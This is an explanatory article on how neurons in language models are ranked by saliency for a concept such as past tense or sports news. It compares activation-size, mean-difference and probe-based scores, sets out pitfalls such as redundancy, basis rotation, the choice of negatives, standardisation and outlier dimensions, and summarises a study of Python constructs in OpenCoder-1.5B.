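# Saliency rankings of neurons for a concept: how they are computed, compared and tested

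## What a saliency ranking of neurons states

A saliency ranking of neurons lists the units in a neural network by saliency score, which estimates how much each unit matters for a chosen concept, such as past tense, plural number or sports news. Researchers who study language models use these rankings to pick a few neurons out of thousands to examine more closely or change. Three scores are in common use, and they often rank different neurons highest. They are the average size of a neuron's activation, the contrast between its mean activations with and without the concept, and the size of its weight in a classifier trained to detect the concept.

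### Neurons, concepts and scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token as the text passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. The running sum is the residual stream. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the step that an MLP performs on a token's vector h in a form equivalent to

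h_new = h + V σ(W γ(h) + b) + b′

Here γ rescales the vector, the matrix W turns it into a longer list of intermediate numbers, σ applies a nonlinear function to each of those numbers separately, and V converts the result back to the original length. The vectors b and b′ are learned constants.

A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, and its activation is the value of that coordinate on a particular input. A hidden-state neuron is a coordinate of a layer's output, h_new. An MLP neuron is a coordinate of the longer list just after σ. The smaller version of BERT, a text encoder, has 768 hidden-state neurons and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. Papers use "neuron" for both kinds. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses it only for MLP neurons, while *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi) uses it for a single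 dimension of any component's output.

In a saliency ranking, a concept is a property for which someone has labelled the inputs. The property can apply to individual words (being a noun, ending in "ed", naming a city) or to whole texts (being a question or sports news). Most scores cannot be computed without these labels.

The formal definition comes from Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Take a layer whose output has d neurons, and a concept c. A saliency metric gives each neuron j a score s(j, c). The saliency ranking gives each neuron a rank r(j, c), so that

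r(j, c) < r(i, c) whenever s(j, c) > s(i, c),

and the d ranks together form a permutation of the numbers 1 to d. The top-k set contains the neurons with ranks 1 to k. If three neurons score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, their ranks are 3, 1 and 2, and the top-2 set consists of neurons 2 and 3. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, write the permutation the other way round, as the list of neurons from best to worst (2, 3, 1), which carries the same information.

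Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between neurons. Scores of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.01 give the same ranking as scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A ranking also has no zero point, so some neuron comes first even if no neuron in the layer has anything to do with the concept. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) lists the lack of a threshold among the reasons much of the field stopped reading neurons directly. A neuron's score also depends on the examples used to compute it. In Wilam's example, the for loop in program code, a neuron's activation changes with the variable names, the nesting and the surrounding lines, so a single score summarises the neuron's activations over a distribution of inputs that the researcher chose.

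### Why researchers rank neurons

Scoring variables one at a time and sorting them is an old technique in statistics. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes its use on gene data, where a study may have 6,000 to 60,000 genes and fewer than 100 patients. A scoring function rates how well each gene separates the sick from the healthy, and the top-ranked genes become leads for new drugs.

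Wilam traces the question of which units in a neural network respond to a concept back to Karpathy and colleagues (2016) and Bau and colleagues (2017), who inspected hidden units. Others had found individual neurons in language networks that tracked length or sentiment. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked all the neurons of a network for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Their networks were LSTMs, an older design than the transformer, but their reasons for ranking still apply. They wanted to understand the networks, and they hoped to shrink models by removing unimportant neurons and to reduce bias by finding the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender.

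Controlling a model's behaviour has since become a more prominent aim. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of such work, describes a study in which Shi and colleagues scored neurons by how much they contributed to processing a prompt that conflicts with what the model has memorised. They then reweighted the high-scoring neurons to make the model follow the prompt. The survey also recommends gradient-based rankings as a first step when there are too many candidates to test one by one.

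Instead of ranking neurons, much interpretability research now trains a second model on the activations, typically a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses them as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to Wilam, the older approach has the advantage of identifying the model's own neurons, which a researcher can then remove to find out what they do.

### Three claims behind a high rank

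Someone who reads that neuron 412 ranks first for "past tense" may conclude that the neuron responds to past tense, that past tense can be read from it, or that the model uses it for past tense. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The claim that a neuron responds to a concept can mean that its activations on examples of the concept are large, or that they differ from its activations on other inputs. A neuron with large activations on every input may respond to past-tense verbs only in the first sense.

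A concept can be read from a neuron if an observer who knows only the neuron's activation can guess the label better than chance. The activation doesn't have to be large when the concept is present. For example, a neuron that stays near zero on sports news and is strongly active on everything else lets an observer recognise sports news very well. The usual test for this claim is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the concept from activations.

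Saying that a model uses neurons for a concept is a claim about how they affect the rest of the model. Antverg and Belinkov define use strictly. Changing the neurons should change the model's prediction with respect to the concept and nothing else, so an intervention on tense should turn "sleeps" into "slept" and not into an unrelated word. Neither a strong response nor a readable label guarantees this. In the formula for the MLP block, neuron j affects the residual stream through its activation multiplied by column j of V. If that column is close to zero, later layers receive almost nothing from the neuron, however strongly and selectively it fires. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) makes the same objection to ranking by activation size alone, which measures how strongly a neuron responds to an input but not how it influences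 later computation.

The difference between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses has drawn the most attention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites a test in which Elazar and colleagues located a feature's direction in activation space with a linear probe, deleted that direction, and measured how much worse the model performed. Deleting a feature can have little effect even if the feature is easy to decode. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar mismatch for rankings of single neurons in a multilingual version of BERT. The ranking that most helped a classifier given only a few neurons was not the most effective for changing the model's output. A simple comparison of mean activations was middling at best in the classifier test, but in most cases it was better than that ranking at changing the output.

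Conversely, Sajjad and colleagues note that methods which trace a prediction back to neurons find the neurons that matter for the prediction, but don't identify which concept those neurons have learned. If removing a neuron reduces the output to nonsense, the model uses that neuron, but this doesn't show that the neuron represents a particular concept such as past tense.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a report that a small set of neurons accounts for hallucination, the production of false statements by a language model. A sparse probe, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, found sets that predicted hallucination well. Suppressing the set as a whole also changed the model's accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the claim that hallucination is located in these particular neurons did not hold up, because the probe had picked representatives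 from clusters of correlated neurons, and it selected no neuron on all three of the question-answering datasets. A ranking can at most support the claim that a neuron matters, not that it is the only one that does.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons inside attention heads in two ways, by the effect of ablating them and by how much information they carried about the answer. In three of the five models, a single neuron separated the cases as well as the whole head did, or nearly as well, but the two rankings disagreed about which neuron it was. The paper's explanation is that several neurons carry overlapping versions of one signal.

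### Why the top k neurons need not be the best k

Overlap of this kind also means that the top ten neurons in a ranking may not be the best group of ten. A saliency score rates each neuron alone, but the value of a group depends on what each neuron adds to the others.

Two neurons that carry exact copies of a signal get the same score and sit next to each other in the ranking, although the second adds nothing to the first. Guyon and Elisseeff show that single scores cannot identify such redundancy. In one of their constructions, two variables have identical distributions and independent noise, with the two classes centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Using both variables increases the distance between the centres from 2 to 2√2 while the noise stays the same, so the second variable helps separate the classes. In another, each variable has the same distribution as before, but the noise in the two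 is almost perfectly correlated, so the second variable adds almost nothing. Any method that scores one variable at a time gives both cases the same scores.

The opposite failure is also possible. Let two neurons each be either on or off, and let the concept be present when exactly one of them is on. Each neuron alone predicts the concept no better than a coin toss, and the pair predicts it perfectly. Now add a third, unrelated neuron that is right 70% of the time. The best single neuron is the third, and the best pair leaves it out. No ordering of these three neurons can have the best set of one and the best set of two both at its head, so the trouble lies in the format of a ranking and not only in the choice of score. (A linear classifier could not exploit the on-off pair, so "best" also depends on the classifier one has in mind.)

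Language models spread features over groups of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found early layers representing compound words such as "social security" through combinations of neurons, each of which also fires on many unrelated phrases.

Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, prove that little can be inferred about a set of features from its parts. They rate each set by the error of the best possible classifier that uses only that set. Adding a feature can never increase this error, but any strict ordering of the sets that respects this rule occurs for some probability distribution. For example, the best pair may consist of the two features that are worst individually. A method that skips even one set of size k will therefore miss the best set of that size on some distribution, possibly by a wide margin.

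Checking every set of neurons is impractical, since there are about 1.9 × 10²² ways to choose 10 neurons from 768. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to solve every instance in time polynomial in the number of neurons unless P = NP. Papers on neurons often cite *Computing Optimal Subsets*, by Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, for this, but its theorems concern a different task, choosing a preferred collection of items such as the members of a committee. A more closely related problem is regression with at most k of p variables, which is NP-hard and is treated in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015). *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) shows that, under a standard complexity hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even an approximate fit, even when it is allowed considerably more than k variables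 and a perfect fit with k variables exists.

These statements concern the worst case. The 2015 work on best subsets showed that mixed-integer optimisation can solve the regression problem in practice. Gurnee and colleagues used a related method to find provably optimal sets of neurons for small k. But they first discarded all but the neurons with the largest differences in mean activation, so the sets are proven optimal only among the neurons that remained. The on-off pair above would have been discarded. For larger sets, researchers mostly score neurons individually. Computing and sorting d scores takes little compute and, according to Guyon and Elisseeff, is less prone to overfitting than searching over sets.

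### Four invented neurons

A small invented example lets the reader compare the scores by hand. Three concepts, sports, business and science, are equally common among the inputs, and sports is the target concept. The layer has four neurons. Within each concept, a neuron's value is either its mean for that concept plus s or that mean minus s, equally often and independently of the other neurons.

| Neuron | Mean on sports | Mean on business | Mean on science | s |
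|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| D | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

On sports inputs, A is 12 or 8, B is 3 or 1, C is 1 or −1, and D is −1.25 or −1.75. Real activations vary continuously, and Haider and colleagues found that their distribution is roughly bell-shaped within each concept. The two values for each neuron represent that spread and keep the arithmetic exact, so the gap of 0.1 between A's means should be treated as tiny relative to a spread of 2.

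Neuron A has large activations on every topic, and they barely change from one topic to another. B rises on sports, with a fair amount of noise. C averages zero on sports and moves in opposite directions on the other two topics. D has small activations throughout, but they reliably drop on sports. The table gives only activations, so it can settle questions about how the four neurons respond and what can be read from them. Claims about how the model uses these neurons would also require looking at later layers.

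## Choosing the units, the examples and the scale

Before scoring neurons, a researcher has to decide which activations to read, which examples to use, and whether to rescale the activations. Each decision can change the ranking even if the scoring method stays the same.

### Hidden-state neurons or MLP neurons

The architecture of a transformer fixes its MLP neurons much more firmly than its hidden-state neurons, because the nonlinearity in an MLP acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0) instead. Because the results differ, adjusting the neighbouring weights cannot in general compensate for a rotation of the neurons. However, *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that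 any MLP with a coordinatewise nonlinearity computes the same function if its neurons are reordered along with their weights. Researchers say that a layer with such a nonlinearity has a privileged basis.

The hidden state has no such protection. Every block reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose that every writing matrix also applies a rotation Q and every reading matrix undoes it. All hidden states are now different, but the activations inside the blocks and the model's output are the same. The normalisation step does not interfere, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains for RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a measure of its length. A rotation leaves the length unchanged, so

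RMSNorm(h) = Qᵀ RMSNorm(Qh)

If the model also rescales each coordinate after normalising, those scale factors must first be moved into the adjacent weights. The result applies to models that normalise before each block, as most current models do. BERT normalises after each block, so its learned scales act on the residual stream and the equivalence is not exact.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the matrices of a 200-million-parameter model by a random rotation, and the loss, about 3.02 nats, barely changed. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, use rotation to prune models. They rotate the residual stream until the directions they consider unimportant line up with coordinates, then delete those coordinates.

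Such a rotation can change a ranking of hidden-state neurons. Suppose that neurons B and C of the invented example are hidden-state neurons. The difference between sports and the other two topics together is 2 for B and 0 for C. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates are (B + C)/√2 and (C − B)/√2, and the differences are 1.41 and −1.41. B ranked clearly above C, but the new coordinates tie in absolute size, even though the model behaves identically.

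Training may still favour the original coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, whereas a random rotation spreads such extremes over all coordinates. They suspected Adam, the optimiser that updated the weights, because it rescales the update for each weight separately. Later experiments support this. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent has no privileged basis in its residual stream. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) nearly eliminates the extreme activations by computing the running averages of an Adam-like optimiser in a rotated basis. Singh (2026) gives the mathematical reason in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*: Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient,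 and squaring does not commute with rotation.

These experiments show that extreme values line up with coordinates, but not whether concepts such as past tense or sports news do. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, distinguished AI-written from human text with 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy using only 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 hidden-state coordinates. Those coordinates therefore carry a usable signal, but coordinates of a rotated basis might too.

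To check whether a concept is concentrated in the model's own coordinates, one can compare the vector of mean differences with a random rotation of it. Rotation preserves the vector's length and changes only how it is distributed over coordinates. With 768 coordinates, the largest entry after a random rotation is typically about an eighth of the vector's length. If the top neuron's entry in the original vector is a far larger fraction than that, the concept is concentrated in the model's own coordinates.

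In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of coordinate on subject-verb agreement. They ranked units in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice between a singular and a plural verb, kept the top k, and replaced the rest with their mean activations. Preserving the model's choice took about 100 times fewer MLP neurons than MLP output coordinates, which are in the residual stream's basis. They hypothesise that the MLP neurons' privileged basis explains the gap. The result favours MLP neurons for naming components of a model. Hidden-state neurons remain reasonable for studying what a layer passes on, provided that nobody treats the individual coordinates as given by the architecture.

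### Layer, position and pooling

Many concepts are easier to separate in some layers than in others. Haider and colleagues found that in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, neurons' activations on different topics overlap heavily in early layers and begin to separate around layers 5 and 6. They rank neurons in the penultimate layer. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) ranks the neurons in each layer separately, while Blicharz and Grunwald join all 12 layers into one list. In a joint list, a layer with generally larger activations can fill the top places unless the researcher rescales the neurons.

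When a concept applies to words, it is natural to measure a neuron's activation on each word. Tokenizers often split a word into several pieces, so one has to choose a piece or average over them. Averaging can cancel a response. If a neuron's activations on the two pieces of a word are 3 and −3, their average is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 3. A score based on absolute activation therefore depends on whether one takes the absolute value before or after averaging.

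For a concept that applies to whole texts, researchers either read neuron activations at one token position or pool them over all positions. Blicharz and Grunwald read them at BERT's CLS token, a special token at the start of the input. Mean pooling favours neurons with a steady response. Suppose that in a 50-token article one neuron is at 10 for a single token and at 0 elsewhere, while another stays at 1 throughout. Their means are 0.2 and 1, and their maxima are 10 and 1, so mean and max pooling rank them in opposite orders.

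The same word can enter a model as different tokens. In OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, the keyword "for" at the start of a line and the same keyword after an indent are different tokens. Wilam reports that their input vectors are as unrelated as those of a random pair of tokens. Wilam therefore includes a construct only if at least 80% of its prompts have the same token at the position being read. Of 188 Python constructs, 169 passed.

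### Negative examples and class balance

A ranking for past tense depends on what the researcher compares past-tense verbs with. For the probes in their comparison, Fan and colleagues used as many negative examples as positive ones, drew the negatives at random from all words outside the concept, and dropped concepts with fewer than 200 examples. Random words are easy to collect, but most of them differ from past-tense verbs in more than tense. If one in ten of the negatives is a verb, a neuron with an activation of 1 on every verb and 0 on every other word has a mean activation 0.9 higher on past-tense verbs than on the negatives. That is a strong score, even though the neuron does not distinguish between tenses. If the negatives are all present-tense verbs, the difference is 0.

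The negatives should therefore share as much with the positives as possible, apart from the concept. However, the comparison then finds only neurons that distinguish the concept from close alternatives. A neuron that detects verbs may well help the model process past tense, but comparing past-tense verbs with other verbs will not reveal it.

The ranking also depends on the mix of topics within the negatives. In the invented example, neuron C has a difference of 0 when the negatives contain equal amounts of business and science, −1.5 with three business articles for every science article, and −3 with business alone. At −3, C is the top neuron by absolute difference, ahead of B at 2. C would thus rank higher for sports in a dataset that happens to contain more business news. Blicharz and Grunwald guarded against this by sampling 3,750 human and 3,750 AI-written texts per generator, balanced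 over six domains such as news and reviews.

The balance between positive and negative examples affects any mean or spread computed over the pooled examples. It also affects a probe, whose selection of neurons varies with the number of examples as well. It does not affect a difference between two class means, because each mean is divided by the size of its own class. Rankings by mean absolute activation, in the form Haider and colleagues use, are also unaffected because they average only over examples of the concept. However, neurons like A in the invented example can rank high in them.

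### The scale of each neuron

Neurons differ in their usual level and spread, and in some models part of that difference has no meaning at all. Many recent language models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU. Leaving out constants, its neuron j has the activation

aⱼ(x) = SiLU(gⱼ · x)(uⱼ · x)

and adds aⱼ(x)dⱼ to the residual stream. Here SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, gⱼ and uⱼ are learned input weights, and dⱼ is the neuron's learned output vector. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out an exact symmetry: multiply uⱼ by a constant c and divide dⱼ by c, and the neuron's contribution is the same for every input. With c = 10, the neuron has activations ten times larger and would climb any ranking by raw size. With c = −1, every activation changes sign. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), ReLU networks permit a similar rescaling, but networks with GELU,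 the nonlinearity in BERT and GPT-2, do not.

The usual remedy is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean over a reference set of inputs and dividing by its standard deviation over the same set. This cancels c up to its sign. Multiplying the activation by the length of dⱼ instead also removes the arbitrary factor, and it preserves the size of what the neuron writes.

Standardising reverses the order of the top two neurons in the invented example. The table's reference set contains all three topics in equal shares.

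| Neuron | Sports mean minus mean on the other topics | Standard deviation over all topics | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 2.00 | −0.05 |
| B | 2 | 1.37 | 1.46 |
| C | 0 | 2.65 | 0 |
| D | −1.5 | 0.75 | −2.00 |

When neurons are ranked by absolute value, neuron B comes first before standardising and neuron D comes first afterwards, because D's response is smaller in raw units but larger relative to its own variation. If a neuron hardly varies on the reference set, its standard deviation is close to zero and dividing by it can produce an enormous score, so researchers often set a minimum for the divisor.

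### A measured case: Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B

Few papers report how much such choices change a ranking, but Wilam's study measures the effects of several on one model. It uses the MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 24 layers with 6,144 neurons each, or 147,456 in all. Its concepts are 188 Python constructs, including the for loop and built-in functions such as len.

Wilam generates three sets of prompts with a program that samples variable names, nesting and nearby statements at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.

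- Set A contains the construct in its proper role, such as a for loop.
- Set B contains the same token outside that role, for example the word "for" in a comment or a string.
- Set C contains ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

Set B supplies the close negatives. A neuron that responds to the token "for" wherever it occurs has similar means on A and B, and the subtraction removes it. Set C supplies the scale. For each neuron, Wilam computes the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of its activations on C, and converts an activation x on an A or B prompt to

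z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀

The neuron's score is its mean z over A minus its mean z over B. A score of 2 means that the neuron's response to the construct exceeds its response to the bare token by two of its ordinary standard deviations. Because a neuron's usual behaviour varies with the position at which it is read, μ₀ and σ₀ are computed separately for four classes of token, such as keyword or identifier, in each fifth of the prompt, which gives 20 kinds of position. The 147,456 scores for one construct form its profile.

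To measure how much of a profile is due to chance, Wilam draws A and B twice, with 720 prompts per set in each draw. The median cosine between the two profiles, over all 188 constructs, is 0.986. Wilam uses the distance between a construct's two profiles, √(2(1 − cosine)), as the unit of noise for that construct. At the median cosine, this distance is 0.17. The two draws agree less about which neurons rank highest. For the `for` loop, the cosine is 0.984, but the two sets of top neurons (the highest-scoring 5%, or 7,373 neurons) share only 87% of their members. Agreement between the draws also somewhat overstates how reproducible the profiles are, because both draws use the same eight basic code patterns per construct and vary only the surroundings. For statistical intervals, Wilam resamples the patterns instead.

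Two null tests check whether the arithmetic would produce a profile without any real difference between A and B. One shuffles the labels A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. On the 31 constructs for which Wilam had stored the necessary data, the real profile was a median 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles, and 12.8 times as large as that of the split halves. The lowest ratio for any construct was 6.0. So the profiles reflect some difference between A and B, but the tests cannot show that this difference is the construct's role. For eight compound statements, including `for`, `if` and `while`, part of the difference comes from the other constructs in the prompts, which also differ between A and B. Correcting for this, where the data allowed it, changed which neurons were named for the `with` statement but not for the `for` loop.

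The choice of scale changed the top sets more than redrawing the prompts did. When Wilam standardised with fewer kinds of position, the new top sets shared a median of 73 to 87% of their neurons with the original ones (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.57 to 0.77), depending on how coarse the division was. For 78 to 167 of the 169 admitted constructs, again depending on the division, this overlap was lower than the overlap between the two draws of prompts. A researcher who standardised each neuron once, over all positions, would therefore name a noticeably different set from the same activations.

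The mix of prompts also mattered. Changing the proportions of the logged factors moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, and by less than one unit for only four of the 188 constructs. Two published rankings can therefore disagree because their examples come in different proportions, even if each team gets nearly identical results from repeated draws. More examples of the same kind would not help, because for the typical construct, the profile from 56 prompts already had a cosine of 0.99 with the profile from all 720.

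Close negatives also changed which neurons ranked highest. The token `for` appears in both loops and comprehensions (compact expressions that build a list). The top sets for these two uses share only about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 5% for random sets and 87% for two samples of loop examples. The overlap would have been much higher if the neurons responded only to the token.

Finally, Wilam tested whether the model uses the named neurons. For 16 constructs, the prompts contain positions where Python's grammar determines the next token, such as the colon after try. Zeroing the construct's top 5% of neurons raised the loss at these positions more than zeroing a random set of equal size. At the last checkpoint, the median excess was 0.40 nats (95% interval 0.10 to 0.70). An excess of 0.40 nats means that the probability of the correct token is, on a geometric average, about two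 thirds of what it is with the random set zeroed. The excess was positive for 14 of the 16 constructs and largest for try, at 5.95 nats.

This is good evidence that the top sets contain neurons the model depends on at those positions. It is weaker evidence for the ranking itself, since removing 7,373 neurons at once does not test their order. It also does not show that the finer standardisation is better, because the median excess was higher, at 0.73 nats, with a single mean and standard deviation per neuron. Wilam attributes this to the coarser scale including neurons whose activations are large only because of their position in the prompt, and to ablation having a larger effect on neurons with larger activations. If so, random sets are too lenient a control, and sets matched for typical activation size would be a stricter one.

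The study covers one model and one programming language. Its prompts are generated and short (the median length is 55 tokens), and Wilam did not compare them with real code. The reference set may not match OpenCoder's training data, which was not released and spans 607 languages. The design should also work for natural language, where a tagger could identify a word's role, but the numbers may differ.

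### What to record

Another person can repeat a ranking only with the following information.

- **Model and units:** the exact model and checkpoint, the layers, and the vector read. For a gated MLP, say whether the activation comes before or after the multiplication by the gate. The checkpoint matters because Wilam's profiles moved by a median of 3.56 noise units over 1,000 training steps, even after some 84 billion tokens.
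- **Position:** the token or tokens read, the pooling rule, the treatment of words split into pieces, and whether absolute values precede averaging.
- **Examples:** the source, number and proportions of positives and negatives, preferably with the texts themselves and the random seed.
- **Scale:** the inputs that supplied each neuron's mean and standard deviation, any grouping by position, and any minimum on the divisor.
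- **Stability:** the size of the top-k set, and its overlap with the set from an independent draw of examples.

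## Ranking by the size of the activation

The simplest saliency score is the average size of a neuron's activation on examples of the concept. To compute it, Haider and colleagues run the model on a labelled dataset, store one layer's activations, and keep the examples that carry the concept's label. They then average each neuron's absolute activation over those examples. If H_c is the set of examples of concept c, and h_j(x) is the activation of neuron j on example x, the mean absolute activation is

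s(j, c) = (1/|H_c|) Σ |h_j(x)|, summed over all x in H_c

They take absolute values because strongly negative activations also carry information. In the invented example, neuron D averages −1.5 on sports, so a ranking by signed means would put it last. They take the absolute values before averaging so that positive and negative activations don't cancel out. Neuron C's activation on sports is always 1 or −1, so its mean is 0 but its mean absolute activation is 1. The scores for sports are therefore 10 for A, 2 for B, 1.5 for D and 1 for C.

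Neuron C scores above zero only because its activation varies. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve centred on zero, their mean absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations. The score combines a neuron's usual level with its spread, so a neuron can rank high just because its activation varies widely.

### What "max activation" refers to

Haider and colleagues call this ranking "max activation", but no maximum appears in the formula, and other researchers use similar names for different procedures.

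Some researchers rank neurons by their single highest activation. On sports, the invented neurons' highest values are 12 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and −1.25 for D, so D drops from third place to last. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, selected the ten neurons in each layer that reached the highest values at any token of the model's response. They also counted how many neurons entered the top ten only when the prompt described a person's demographic group. Of their five models, DeepSeek-R1-7B had the most such neurons, yet its answers were the hardest to steer towards the group's views.

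A third procedure keeps the neuron fixed and lists the texts that activate it most, from which a person guesses what the neuron responds to. The introduction to Haider and colleagues' paper uses "maximal activation analysis" in this sense, although their appendix defines it as the average above. The two methods can suggest different concepts for the same neuron. Neuron A ranks first for sports, but it reaches its highest value, 12.1, only on business and science articles, so no sports article would head its list.

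Haider and colleagues credit their metric to Frankle and Carbin (2018), *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, but the method in that paper ranks weights, the individual connections of a network, rather than neurons. Frankle and Carbin train an image classifier, delete the weights with the smallest absolute values in each layer, reset the remaining ones to their values from before training, and train again. They found networks with 10 to 20% of the original weights, or fewer, that matched the original's accuracy in no more training steps. Their ranking requires neither activations nor concept labels. Its only similarity to mean absolute activation is the premise that larger numbers matter more, so the appendix by Haider and colleagues is the better reference for the formula.

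### No comparison with other concepts

The formula sums only over examples of the concept, so replacing every business and science article in the dataset would not change the ranking for sports.

| Neuron | Sports | Business | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neuron A ranks first for all three topics. Any neuron whose activation is the largest in absolute value on every input will rank first for every concept. Each neuron also gets the same score for business as for science. C is always positive on business and always negative on science, but taking the absolute value removes this difference, which is the only one that would distinguish the two topics.

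Haider and colleagues show a real neuron that resembles A. In a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify news, neuron 675 is among the top 5% for all four topics, but its activations on the four topics overlap completely.

### Outlier dimensions

Neurons like A are fairly common in the hidden states of transformers, where they are called outlier dimensions. They have very large activations on almost all inputs.

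Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, used the model's weights to find outlier coordinates. Each BERT layer ends with a normalisation step, which has a learned scaling factor and a learned bias for every coordinate. They looked for coordinates where both values were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, only coordinates 308 and 381 met this test. On Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large activations at these coordinates. Two published copies of BERT-base had their outliers at different positions and with different signs, so the architecture alone does not determine the positions.

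Zeroing the scaling factors and biases of both outlier coordinates in all 12 layers raised BERT's loss at predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of other coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Zeroing the outliers in only the last layer also did little harm.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same phenomenon while studying cosine similarity, a common measure of how similar two activation vectors are. In the last layer of XLNet, another text model, one coordinate had a mean activation of 180. The others averaged about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the other activations are roughly normally distributed, their mean absolute activation is about 0.6, so the outlier scores about 300 times higher. It would rank first for any concept, including past tense and sports news. Yet when Timkey and van Schijndel set it to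 zero in that layer, the model's predictions hardly changed. Zeroing the dominant coordinates of GPT-2's last layer had a similarly small effect.

These findings are compatible with the damage in BERT, since Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer at a time and Kovaleva and colleagues changed all of them. A coordinate can matter greatly to the whole model but very little in the layer being ranked. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) counts a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if disabling it does at least five times as much damage as usual on a test task. Outliers chosen this way cannot serve as evidence that large neurons are important, because importance is part of the definition.

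More recent models also have outlier dimensions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They pooled the absolute activations of all coordinates on 50,000 text fragments. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median activation was in the top 1% of this pool. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of several thousand coordinates.

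Zeroing these few coordinates lowered the accuracy of next-token prediction by 4.7 to 19.2 percentage points in six of the models and by at most 0.4 in the other two. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raise the probability of frequent tokens. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed everything except the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, most often "the". A neuron can therefore rank first for sports and change the output when removed without having any particular connection with sports.

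Fine-tuning does not remove the problem. According to *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), the three strongest outlier dimensions of GPT-2 remained the same after fine-tuning on every task tested. Rankings from separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 may therefore share their top neurons even if the tasks are unrelated.

### Spikes on a few tokens

Massive activations are a related phenomenon that affects only a few tokens, often the first in the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write extreme values into a few coordinates, the residual stream carries these values through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them by adding opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer.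 The top neurons of two neighbouring layers can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Massive activations depend little on the meaning of the text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed Llama 3.2 1B sequences of random tokens and still found massive activations on the first token. In this model they can reach about 400. A single coordinate of the input to one MLP triggered them. On the first token of one such sequence, that coordinate was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value.

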